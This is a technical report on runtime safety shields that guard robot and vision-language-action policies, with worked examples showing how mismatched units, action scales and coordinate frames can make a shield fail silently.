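# How Runtime Safety Shields for Robots Fail, and How to Verify Them

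## What a runtime shield does and what its guarantee assumes

A runtime safety shield is software that sits between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the motors that carry them out. It checks each proposed action against a safety rule, such as keeping the hand on one side of a plane. It then passes the action on, changes it, or substitutes something safer, for example a controlled stop. Control engineers also call it a safety filter or a run time assurance system. The part that chooses actions is now often a *policy*, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that developers train on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error instead of programming by hand.

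Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) does not guarantee safe behaviour during learning or after deployment, even when the training penalises unsafe actions. Training on demonstrations gives no such guarantee either. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm motions, on simulated tabletop tasks with an unrelated object in the way. The policy finished 62.93% of the episodes and disturbed the object by more than a millimetre in 65.62% of all episodes, which the task score alone would not show.

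Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, also observe that a shield is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because the verifier can ignore how well the controller does its task. The work does not grow when the controller grows, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They do not offer this as a reason to put an untested controller behind a shield, since some confidence in the controller is still necessary. In their leading example, the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

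*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a shield into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback that can keep the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what to send when the action fails the check. The monitor often uses a *barrier function* h, a number computed from the robot's state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. A state counts as safe only if the robot can also avoid failure from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. A useful h is therefore already negative for that car. The states where h is zero or more should form a *forward invariant* set, meaning that the controlled system never leaves it once inside. A shield's guarantee is usually this forward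 invariance.

### Four designs

One design comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. The developer specifies the forbidden states and writes an abstract model of the surroundings, and an algorithm computes the shield from the two. Könighofer and colleagues describe this computation as a game against the environment. The algorithm works backward from the forbidden states, marking as dangerous every state from which the environment could force a violation, until there are no more to mark. The shield then permits every action that keeps the robot in the unmarked states and blocks the rest. In their example of a delivery drone on a grid, a cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind could push the drone into the wall whichever way it steers. Where this worst-case approach forbids too much, a probabilistic version permits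 an action if the lowest achievable risk of a violation within a set number of steps stays under a threshold. However, a policy that takes the permitted risk at every step can still exceed the limit overall. These shields can handle models with billions of states, but a robot arm, which moves continuously, requires either dividing its state space into cells or using a different technique.

Barrier-function filters work directly on continuous motion. The designer supplies h, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as the system nears the boundary of the safe set, where h may not fall at all. At every cycle, the filter solves a small quadratic program to find the command closest to the policy's that respects this limit. Finding a valid h is the hard part, because distance to an obstacle is not enough for a machine that cannot stop instantly. Wang and colleagues discuss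 a second way to find one, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which numerically computes the largest possible safe set but in its classical form suits only systems with few state variables.

Predictive filters look ahead by simulation. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) contrasts such rollout-based monitors with value-based ones, which evaluate a function like h. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistance, has a shield that predicts where the next several actions will take the gripper and any carried object, then measures their distance to obstacles. It releases the part of the sequence that is safe to execute, or commands a short retreat if the first action fails this check. The prediction uses the arm's recent motion as well as the commanded increments, because the increments alone do not determine where the gripper ends up. Other predictive filters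 build on model predictive control, which replans over a short horizon at every step. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) modifies the normal plan so that a safe fallback plan always remains available.

Simplex, which pairs two complete controllers, may be the oldest of the four ideas that engineers still use under its own name. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts, it began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran. A high-performance controller without guarantees runs until a monitor finds the system too close to danger, and then a simple, trusted controller takes over. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lists several designs derived from it, including Neural Simplex, in which the trusted controller passes some information back to reduce needless takeovers.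 Simplex restricts the high-performance controller to states from which the trusted one can certifiably recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, and they attribute chattering, a rapid alternation between commands, to optimisation-based filters. Wang and colleagues instead attribute chattering to switching between controllers and call the optimised correction smooth. It seems safer to measure chattering on the robot in question than to infer it from the design.

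### A shield around a vision-language-action policy

The barrier-function design has become a common choice for VLA policies. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes such a filter and cites two earlier layers, one that enforces collision avoidance and one for constraints that depend on what an object is. The fullest recent example is a system from the California Institute of Technology. In *VLPSA* (2026), Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a Franka FR3 arm, with π0.5 as the policy.

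On the physical arm, the software queries the policy ten times a second and gets back a chunk of 16 actions, which it treats as a path to follow. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras feed a map of occupied and free space. Forty times a second, a solver computes h from that map by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. The resulting function is smooth and is positive throughout the free space. The filter runs 150 times a second. It limits how quickly h may fall at each of several hundred sample points on the arm, and it picks the joint velocities that follow the policy's path as closely as those limits allow. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds sample points for it.

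In 1,600 simulated episodes, adding the new filter to π0.5 raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. An earlier filter that guarded only the end effector, the hand at the tip of the arm, had higher task success (68.1%) but avoided collisions in fewer episodes (73.0%). The two filters were about level on tasks completed without a collision, at 52.1% and 54.4%. The new filter therefore led to far fewer collisions than the earlier one, but it also kept the robot from finishing tasks it would otherwise have completed, some of them unsafely.

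The theorem behind the filter would lead one to expect no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to obstacles the cameras never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator's contact physics that stopped the arm from following its commanded velocity. Their guarantee assumes that perception never underestimates an obstacle and that the arm tracks its commands, and both assumptions failed. Safety also depends on a learned object detector, because its bounding boxes determine which part of the map the software clears so that the robot may touch its target. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. By that division, the theorem is formal and the 91.2% is empirical, and neither can substitute for the other.

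### The hand and the plane

A simpler example shows what such a theorem relies on. A robot hand moves in a straight line toward a plane it must not cross. Its foremost point is at x = 0.50 m and the plane is at 0.60 m. The barrier function is the remaining distance, h = 0.60 − x, which starts at 0.10 m. The rule caps the speed toward the plane, v, at 2h per second, so at this distance the hand may approach at up to 0.20 m/s.

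Suppose the policy proposes 0.50 m/s, which would bring the hand to the plane in a fifth of a second. In one dimension, the closest permitted command is the smaller of the proposed velocity and the maximum permitted velocity, so the shield sends 0.20 m/s. It passes a proposal of 0.10 m/s unchanged, as it does any motion away from the plane.

The shield runs 20 times a second, and the motor controller (the lower-level software that turns commands into motor currents) holds each command until the next one arrives. One step therefore lasts 0.05 s. Write h(k) for the distance at step k and v(k) for the speed that the shield sends. The hand advances by 0.05·v(k), and v(k) is at most 2h(k), so:

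h(k+1) = h(k) − 0.05·v(k) ≥ h(k) − 0.05·2h(k) = 0.9·h(k)

In words, the next h is at least 0.9 times the present h. It follows by induction that h never becomes negative. At step 0, h is 0.10. If h(k) is zero or more, then 0.9·h(k) is too, and h(k+1) is at least that large. Applying the inequality repeatedly also gives a lower bound at every step, h(k) ≥ 0.9^k × 0.10. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, prove the general form by the same recursion, with any factor between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9.

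If the policy keeps pushing toward the plane and the shield allows the maximum each time, the approach looks like this:

| Step | Time (s) | x (m) | h (m) | Speed cap (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.5000 | 0.1000 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5100 | 0.0900 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5190 | 0.0810 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.5651 | 0.0349 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.5878 | 0.0122 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.5985 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

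The hand slows as it approaches the plane and never reaches it. The induction covers only the instants at which the shield runs, and Paredes Salazar and colleagues warn that a system can break its constraint between those instants. That cannot happen here, because the hand's speed is constant between them, so h changes linearly from one non-negative value to the next.

The factor 0.9 is 1 − 2 × 0.05, where 0.05 s is the step length, so the guarantee depends on the step length. If the opening command of 0.20 m/s lasted 0.5 s instead of 0.05 s, the hand would reach the plane, and if it lasted any longer, the hand would pass through.

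### Units, frames, transforms and timestamps

The shield works only with numbers that represent the hand and the plane. The number 0.50 specifies a position only with a *unit*, which here is the metre. The same position in millimetres is 500.

It also needs a *frame*, a coordinate system with an origin and a direction for each axis. The running example uses the frame of the robot's base, with the origin at the base and the x axis pointing at the plane. A camera has its own frame. If it is mounted 0.30 m in front of the base with its axes parallel to the base's, the same hand position is 0.50 m in the base frame and 0.20 m in the camera frame.

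A *transform* converts coordinates from one frame to another. With a rotation R and a displacement t, it converts a point p in the camera frame to base coordinates R·p + t. The parallel camera has no rotation and t is 0.30 m, so the base coordinate is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 m. For a camera at 0.90 m that looks back toward the robot, the rotation reverses the sign of x, so a measurement of 0.40 m becomes −0.40 + 0.90 = 0.50 m. Converting a velocity uses only the rotation, as long as the two frames do not move relative to each other.

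Real systems chain several transforms. The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues converts the centre of each map cell into the frame of every camera and laser scanner, and it uses the formula above to convert the points of a held object from the hand's frame to the workspace frame. Measured transforms are never exact. The software discards sensor readings close to the arm's surface so that the arm doesn't register as an obstacle to itself. It widens that zone by 2 cm to allow for drift in sensor calibration, noise in the depth readings and the arm's motion during a laser sweep.

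A *timestamp* records when a measurement was taken, which is always before the shield uses it. At 0.20 m/s, a position 50 ms old is off by 10 mm. In the Caltech system, the filter uses each new map for three or four cycles. Transforms also need timestamps if either frame moves, as the hand's frame does whenever a joint turns.

### What the proof takes for granted

The induction states one premise openly, that h is zero or more at the start. It relies on seven others without stating them.

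1. The position is true and current. The x that enters h(k) is where the hand is at step k.
2. The position and the limit share a unit and a frame. Otherwise 0.60 − x is a subtraction of unlike things.
3. The shield and the motor controller read the action alike. The v in the speed cap and the v that moves the hand are one quantity.
4. Every action passes through the shield. The inequality has to hold at each step, with no second route to the motors.
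5. The check finishes in time. The 0.05 in the derivation is a promise about the computer's schedule.
6. A safe action exists. In the example standing still always qualifies.
7. The motion model holds. The hand advances by 0.05·v(k), no more.

The guarantee assumes that a safe action exists and that the motion model is accurate. Both assumptions are part of the model, the mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. In the example, standing still stops being safe once the plane moves toward the hand, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that avoiding a fast obstacle can require more speed than the arm has. In the formal treatment by Könighofer and colleagues, no shield exists where no safe action exists, so the designer has to relax the requirement. The example also lets the hand change speed instantly, whereas a real arm would have to brake at about 0.4 m/s² between the first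 two steps to follow the falling speed cap. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees no longer hold when the machine departs significantly from its model, and they discuss models with explicit uncertainty as a remedy.

The other five premises concern the implementation, which includes the sensors, drivers, messages, conversions and schedules that connect the formulas to a machine. A better motion model does not help satisfy them. An allowance of a few millimetres for disturbances is no use when one component writes metres and another reads millimetres, or when a position is given in the camera's frame and the limit in the base's frame. A computer-checked version of the induction would depend on the same premises.

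Papers on shields sometimes list such conditions. Agarwal lists the assumptions under which the barrier conditions preserve safety, including exact state and geometry and a fixed hazard. He then identifies which assumptions the deployed system relaxes and concludes that the system's reduction in collisions is an empirical result. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) goes further by proposing that a learned controller act only while the supporting assumptions hold, which assumes that the robot can detect when they no longer do.

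The rest of this report covers the five implementation premises. Each can fail while the shield's own arithmetic stays correct. The software computes a positive h from a wrong x, finds that the inequality holds, and sends the command without reporting an error. This is a *silent failure*, in which the shield has stopped protecting but its log looks the same as when it works.

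## Mismatched units and scales

The premises that units are shared and that the action is read the same way are easy to break. A program stores 0.50 metres, 0.50 metres per second and 50% of full speed as plain floating-point numbers, so the subtraction 0.60 − x runs without an error whichever of them x is.

A value can have the wrong dimension, as when a formula that needs a speed receives a distance. It can have the right dimension but the wrong unit, such as millimetres instead of metres or degrees instead of radians. The policy and shield can also use different conventions for the value, because a policy's output may be a speed, a displacement for the next step, a target position or a fraction of some maximum.

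### A speed in place of a position

Many robot programs exchange data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software with standard message types for positions, velocities and other quantities. In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues show ROS code that subtracts one position from another and stores the resulting distance in a message type meant for velocities. In another of their examples, the developer mistyped vth, the robot's turn rate, as dth, its change of heading since the last update, and so put the change of heading in the field for the rate. On a robot that updates 20 times a second, the reported rate would be a twentieth of the true one.

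Suppose a mistake of this kind feeds the hand's velocity into the shield's position input. The hand starts at rest, so the shield computes h = 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 and permits 1.20 m/s. The policy's 0.50 m/s passes. At the next step, the shield subtracts 0.50, gets h = 0.10 and cuts the speed to 0.20 m/s. It then subtracts 0.20, gets h = 0.40 and lets 0.50 m/s through again. The hand moves through 0.500, 0.525, 0.535, 0.560, 0.570, 0.595 and 0.605 m, crossing the plane within 0.3 s. The computed h never falls below 0.10, and the shield intervenes at every second step, so its log would look like that of a working shield.

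### Millimetres and metres

If someone enters the limit as 600, in millimetres, while the position arrives in metres, the shield computes h = 600 − 0.50 = 599.5 and caps the speed at 1,199 m/s. A policy that pushes at 0.50 m/s reaches the plane after 0.2 s, when h is still 599.4, so the shield never acts.

If instead the position arrives as 500 and the limit is 0.60, h is −499.4, and the arm would have to retreat at 998.8 m/s to satisfy the rule. A real shield would clip that to the arm's maximum speed or switch to its fallback, and either way the robot never approaches its task.

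Both faults involve the same factor of a thousand, but people will notice only one of them quickly. If the shield blocks every motion toward the work, the robot is useless from the first minute, and somebody looks for the cause. A shield that never intervenes looks normal to an operator while the policy behaves well, and the fault shows only when the policy heads for the plane. Anyone who plots h would spot the value 599.5 at once, but a log that records only interventions stays empty. Unit faults that remain in working robots are therefore more likely to be the kind that keeps the shield from intervening, since people have already fixed most of the others.

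The position and limit can also share a unit that differs from the one the motors use. If both are in millimetres, h starts at 100 and the cap at 200. The shield compares that cap with a proposed speed in metres per second, so a proposal of 0.30 m/s passes until h is below 0.15 mm. The hand starts at 0.500 m and advances 15 mm per step, reaching 0.590 m after six steps and 0.605 m after the seventh. The shield then computes h = −5 and commands a retreat of 10, which the motor controller reads as 10 m/s.

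Mixing up degrees and radians has the same effect with a smaller factor, about 57. If a shield compares a joint limit of 90 degrees with an angle in radians, the limit never takes effect within a full turn, which is only 6.28 radians. If it compares a limit of 1.57 radians with an angle in degrees, it stops the joint after about a degree and a half.

The obstacle avoidance code in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, had a fault of this kind. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a function that predicts how far the drone will be from an obstacle after a given time. The function subtracts speed multiplied by time, in metres, from the current separation, in centimetres. If the obstacle is 10 m away and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the separation after two seconds should be zero, but the function would compute 1,000 − 10 = 990 cm, or 9.9 m. As a result, the firmware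 did not recognise that the drone would pass too close.

Mixed units are common in this field. MAVLink, the message protocol that ArduPilot uses, gives distances in metres in more than 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others. It gives times in microseconds in more than 100 fields and in milliseconds in 60. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier study of bugs in drone firmware, in which over 10% of all bugs were unit errors and over 30% of the unit errors caused a crash. They also mention the best-known case, the loss of NASA's $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter after developers failed to convert between imperial and metric units.

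### What a policy's action means

A shield can fail even when every value is in metres and seconds. The policy may output how far the hand should move in the next step, while the shield interprets that number as a speed. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely available VLA policy with outputs of this form: it gives changes in position and rotation, together with a gripper command. Suppose the policy in the running example sends 0.03, meaning 0.03 m per step. At 20 steps a second, the commanded speed is 0.6 m/s, but the shield interprets it as 0.03 m/s, well under the cap.

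| Step | x (m) | h (m) | Cap | Number sent | Real motion (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.61 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.61 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

At step 3, the shield intervenes with a value of 0.02, which is correct in the shield's units. It means 0.02 m/s, which would move the hand 1 mm in one step. The robot executes every correction 20 times too large, so the hand moves 20 mm instead and swings back and forth across the plane.

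When the shield sends its maximum, 2h, the next distance should be 0.9·h. If the robot instead moves the full 2h, the next distance is h − 2h = −h, which is the same distance on the other side. Let s be the distance in metres that the robot moves in one step for each unit of the number sent. Then h(k+1) ≥ (1 − 2s)·h(k), with s = 0.05 when the scale is correct. The factor 1 − 2s stays at zero or above until s reaches 0.5, so in this example the guarantee holds with a tenfold error in scale but fails with a twentyfold one. A real arm that needs time to brake tolerates less error.

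A cautious trial with small steps can miss the fault, because the same algebra implies that the hand overshoots the plane by at most half of the policy's step. If an engineer tests the shield with 2 mm steps, the hand ends up no more than 1 mm beyond the plane, which might pass for measurement error.

In the reverse error, the policy sends speeds and the shield treats them as displacements. The shield interprets a harmless 0.10 m/s as 0.10 m per step, or 2 m/s, and cuts it to 0.01 m per step. The motors then execute 0.01 m/s, a twentieth of the permitted speed, and the robot moves so slowly that someone soon notices.

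A shield that confuses absolute and relative targets can completely miss unsafe motion. Suppose a shield checks target positions instead of speeds, and the policy sends displacements of 0.03 m. Four steps move the hand from 0.50 m to 0.62 m, but the shield treats each displacement as the position x = 0.03 m, next to the robot's base, and computes the same safety value, h = 0.57, for all four.

### Documented cases in robot-policy code

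The scale of an action is often set in a configuration file. In the example file in *Composite Controllers*, part of the documentation for the robot simulator robosuite, an arm action between −1 and 1 becomes a displacement between −0.05 and 0.05 along each axis and a rotation between −0.5 and 0.5. At 20 actions a second, an action of 1 along an axis means 1 m/s, provided the arm reaches each target. A shield that mistook the normalised number for a speed in metres per second would get the correct speed only by coincidence. BEHAVIOR's *osc controller*, from another simulator, describes the same kind of controller with a default displacement of 0.2, so an action of 1 at the same rate would mean 4 m/s. The default settings of deoxys, a library of robot controllers, match robosuite's in translation and are twice as large in rotation. In dexsuite, a flag determines whether the controller treats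 the input as a fraction of the range or as a physical quantity.

People who connect a policy to such a controller have to supply the scale factor themselves. In *Verify openvla in robosuite*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user multiplied OpenVLA's displacements by 100 "because the sensitivity is 0.01" and remapped the gripper range from 0 to 1 onto −1 to 1. With the value of 0.05 in robosuite's example file, the right factor would be 20, and 100 would make small motions five times too long. The error would be less obvious in large motions, because the simulator clips any input beyond ±1. An action of 30, meant as 30 mm, is clipped to 1 and moves the hand 50 mm. Clipping therefore limits the damage from a thousandfold error but also makes the motion look plausible.

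YukiShirai (2024), in *OSC controller with control_delta=False does not work in 1.5.0*, reported that robosuite itself kept treating positions as displacements after the user had switched to absolute targets. The arm should have moved 0.1 m along each axis and stopped, but it kept moving. Very similar code had worked in version 1.4.1, and a maintainer agreed that the new logic mishandled this controller. With the scaling in robosuite's example file, a safe target of 0.55 m in the running example would become a displacement of 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 m, repeated at every step. The hand would pass the plane on the fourth step, and a shield that checks the target against 0.60 m would approve all four steps.

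Conventions also change between versions of a library. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* describes such a change in LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. An update replaced joint angles in degrees with a normalised range from −100 to 100 and moved the zero positions, so old recordings "will replay incorrectly if loaded directly". Users must also convert the outputs of policies trained on the old data. For one shoulder joint, the conversion is −(old angle − 90), which reverses the direction. An old safety limit of at most 80 degrees would therefore become a limit of *at least* 10 degrees. A developer who converted the number but kept "at most" would reverse the limit, allowing the angles it was meant to block.

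A second LeRobot change affects where the shield should sit. Older policies carried their normalisation inside the network's weights, so they output actions in the robot's units. Newer ones output normalised actions, which a separate postprocessor converts. A shield that reads actions straight from the policy now gets them before they have been converted to the robot's units. The conversion can also move into the policy. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* advertises a ready-made policy for two low-cost arms with "calibration correction baked in", so a developer who also applies the correction separately would apply it twice.

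Even a correctly placed conversion needs the right constants. maple-robotics' *maple.backend.policy.openvla.OpenVLAPolicy.act*, the documentation of a software interface to OpenVLA, requires the user to name the dataset whose statistics convert the model's output into physical actions. The wrong dataset would probably still produce numbers of a plausible size. *bussing-pi05-droid*, one user's August 2026 model card for a version of π0.5 trained to clear tables, states that the new normalisation statistics include a threefold velocity factor. A shield still using the old statistics would misjudge joint speeds by a factor of three. In *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, the same user explains that an earlier upload had learned absolute poses, "the wrong action space for this stack".

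These reports show that a software update, a configuration file or a retrained model can change the meaning of an action while the array that carries it keeps the same length and type. None of the reports concerns a shield, and none gives a rate for such mix-ups.

### Inferring units from code

Most robot code declares its variables as plain numbers, so a checker first has to work out their units. It then applies the rules of dimensional analysis. Addition, subtraction, comparison and assignment require the same unit on both sides, while multiplication combines units, so metres per second times seconds gives metres.

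*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, 2017) describes Phriky-Units, a tool that checks the units in ROS code without running it. A table, written once, links the fields of ROS's shared message types to their units. The tool carries those units through the program's assignments and arithmetic, and reports each line that breaks a unit rule. It found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, which together contain more than 900,000 lines of code. Of its high-confidence reports, 87% were real inconsistencies, but neither figure measures how many it missed.

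Kate, Ore and colleagues, in *Phys* (2018), estimate that Phriky-Units assigns units to less than a third of the variables that developers define themselves. Their tool, Phys, adds weaker clues and weighs them by probability. For example, a name that contains "speed" suggests metres per second, and a comparison with π suggests radians. Phys gives a clue from a name an initial confidence of 0.7 and one from an assignment 0.95, then combines all the evidence about connected variables to find the most probable unit for each. In 90 files, it reported 103.3% more inconsistencies than Phriky-Units, and 85.3% of its reports were correct.

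One error it found was in the code of a wheeled robot. The program subtracted a speed in metres per second from a wheel's turn rate, leaving out the wheel's radius. The wheels turned in the right direction but at the wrong speed, which engineers tend to blame on the motor controller. Kate and colleagues warn that engineers may then retune the controller to compensate and make the robot unstable.

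However, Phys treats centimetres and metres as the same unit, so it cannot detect the ArduPilot fault, or a limit of 600 where the code needs 0.60. SA4U, a tool by Taylor and colleagues, stores a scale and a coordinate frame with each unit, and the scale distinguishes centimetres from metres. SA4U reads units from MAVLink's definition files. For other variables, it runs the firmware in a simulator and compares their recorded values with physical quantities in known units. A variable that always stays within 5% of the simulated altitude in metres is probably an altitude in metres. A theorem prover then checks whether any consistent assignment of units exists for the whole program.

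SA4U found 14 previously unknown faults in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone autopilot, and Phys found none of them. Thirteen involved a coordinate frame, and two involved different units of the same dimension. Most spanned several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that even simple manual tests expose faults within a single function. SA4U also has a higher rate of false alarms, about 38% in a sample of 32 reports.

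All three tools would have trouble with the shield in the running example. Its limit is a constant, and Phriky-Units and Phys make high-confidence reports only when they have units for everything in the expression. SA4U's simulation stage discards variables that the program writes only once, and programs usually write a safety limit once, when they load it. A solver with no other information about the limit would assign it whatever unit makes 600 − x consistent.

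### Mismatches that developers intend

Canelas and colleagues ran Phys, one such tool, on 970 files of ROS code, and it flagged 180 mismatches in 115 of them. Two of the researchers read the code and sorted the genuine mismatches by whether the developer had intended them and could have avoided them. Ordinary programming errors, such as typos, copied lines and wrong assignments, were a minority.

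Some unit mismatches come from standard methods. A proportional controller multiplies the remaining error, in metres, by a constant to get a speed in metres per second. The units match only if the programmer gives the constant a unit of "per second". Likewise, the shield's rule compares a speed with 2h, which is consistent only if the 2 means 2 per second, and the code does not record that unit. A team that silences warnings on such lines would also silence them on the shield's rule, which is the most important line.

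Robots steered by two wheels are another standard case. Their code often adds the forward speed to the turn rate to get one wheel's speed and subtracts to get the other's, although the two quantities have different units. Multiplying the turn rate by half the distance between the wheels would make the units agree, so the mismatch seems avoidable, though Canelas and colleagues consider it unavoidable. Code that omits this factor in effect sets it to one. The omission resembles the missing wheel radius that Kate and colleagues counted as a bug.

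Other mismatches are deliberate and avoidable. In one program, a constant called max_velocity, set to 0.1, caps both the forward speed in metres per second and the turn rate in radians per second. This works at 0.1, but somebody who raises it to 0.5 to make the robot drive faster may not realise that the robot can now turn five times as fast too. On an arm with a tool reaching 0.30 m from the wrist's axis, the same change could let the tip swing at 0.15 m/s instead of 0.03 m/s. Kate and colleagues had found a constant with the same name and use in the same file, and had counted the two resulting reports as false positives. The accuracy figures for these tools therefore depend partly on what the person checking the reports considers a fault.

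### Unit types and where they stop

Making the unit part of a variable's type can prevent many of these errors. A unit library wraps the plain number in a type such as Metres, and the compiler then rejects code that adds a Metres value to a Seconds value. A well-designed library also converts 600 mm to 0.60 m when code combines it with a length in metres, and it can attach a coordinate frame in a similar way. If the shield used such types throughout, h = 599.5 could not arise inside it.

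Developers seldom use unit-checking tools. Taylor and colleagues explain that somebody has to annotate every variable, which is a lot of work for existing code. Some libraries also slow the program down or check only certain expressions. Popular open-source drone firmware did not use these tools in 2022.

The protection also ends wherever a value enters or leaves the program. A message carries a number, and its unit may exist only in documentation. The receiving program has to wrap the number again, and Metres(600) compiles even if the 600 was in another unit. Analysis tools such as Phys have the same gap because they examine one file at a time, and in ROS the sender and receiver are usually in different files. Canelas and colleagues point out that when a sender misuses a message field on purpose, the tool cannot determine whether the receiver is written to handle that use.

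Configuration files are a second such boundary. The robosuite example lists its output range as six numbers without units, three for displacement and three for rotation. Neural network outputs are a third. LeRobot's policies return an array of plain numbers, which for the table-clearing version of π0.5 holds seven joint velocities followed by a gripper position. No single unit type fits the whole array, and giving each element its own type would only record what the programmer believed the network had learned.

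Sending units and scale along with the data helps prevent mismatches between components. Trossen Robotics' *Updates & Changelog* describes a dataset format from 2025 that switched to storing joint angles in radians and dropped a scaling factor for the gripper. The company added a version tag to the data, which its software checks on loading. A shield could likewise refuse to start if the policy's stated convention, scale or control rate differs from its own.

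A range check at start-up takes even less work. A shield that accepts only limits within a tabletop arm's reach would immediately reject a plane 600 m away. It would not catch the action of 0.03, which is a plausible value in both metres per step and metres per second. Distinguishing between those units requires a test that commands a known motion and measures how far the hand moves.

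## Mismatched coordinate frames

The proof also assumes that the hand's position and the limit are in the same coordinate frame. A unit check cannot confirm this, because a position in the camera's frame and one in the base's frame can both be in metres. Robots have many frames to convert between, since every sensor, wheel and link can have its own. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) mentions a robot with 81. Nearly all the new faults that Taylor and colleagues found in drone autopilots involved a frame.

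### From a pixel to a distance

A shield must locate objects before it can avoid them. Agarwal's multi-link shield for VLA policies is a recent example. It extends AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA* and which guards only the hand.

At the start of an episode, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and a detector draws a box around it in each camera image. A depth sensor supplies a distance d for each pixel (u, v) in the box. Hu and colleagues convert these numbers to a point in space:

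camera point = d · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)

world point = T · camera point

K contains the camera's focal length in pixels and the centre of its image. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point that appears 60 pixels to the right of the centre at a depth of 0.80 m lies 60 × 0.80 / 600 = 0.08 m to the right of the camera's axis. T is the camera's transform, consisting of the rotation R and displacement t in R·p + t. For an arm on a fixed bench, the world frame can be the arm's base frame.

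The software discards stray points and points outside the workspace, then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. The measured joint angles determine the position and orientation of each robot link. Five more ellipsoids move with the gripper, wrist and forearm, but the elbow and upper arm have none. The shield computes an h for each of these five ellipsoids, based on its separation from the obstacle's ellipsoid. It predicts how each link would move under the commanded hand motion, then solves one quadratic program to find the command closest to the original that keeps every h from falling too fast. This limit has the same form as the speed cap in the running example, with a factor of 10 in place of 2.

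Agarwal tested this shield in simulation with a stationary object and five kinds of object motion. The shield reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. A physical SO-101 arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished 11 placements with the shield and 13 without. In a separate simulated test with stationary objects, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand cut collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%.

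All five limits use the same obstacle ellipsoid. An error in one link's ellipsoid weakens only one limit, but an error in the camera's transform T misplaces the obstacle in all five, so guarding more links does not protect against it. Hu and colleagues' theorem for AEGIS assumes that the ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the hand. A wrong T breaks that assumption, so although the proof is still valid, the theorem no longer applies.

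### Wrong frame and wrong direction

Suppose a camera above the bench, 0.50 m ahead of the base, faces forward with its axes parallel to the base's. It measures an obstacle 0.10 m ahead of itself, so the obstacle is at 0.60 m from the base, the same position as the plane in the running example. The hand is again at 0.50 m. The table shows what happens when the software converts this measurement to the base's frame incorrectly. The two right-hand columns give h for a shield that keeps the hand behind a plane and for one that keeps it away from an object.

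| Conversion | Computed position (m) | h, plane (m) | h, object (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.10 + 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong direction: 0.10 − 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Applied twice: 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

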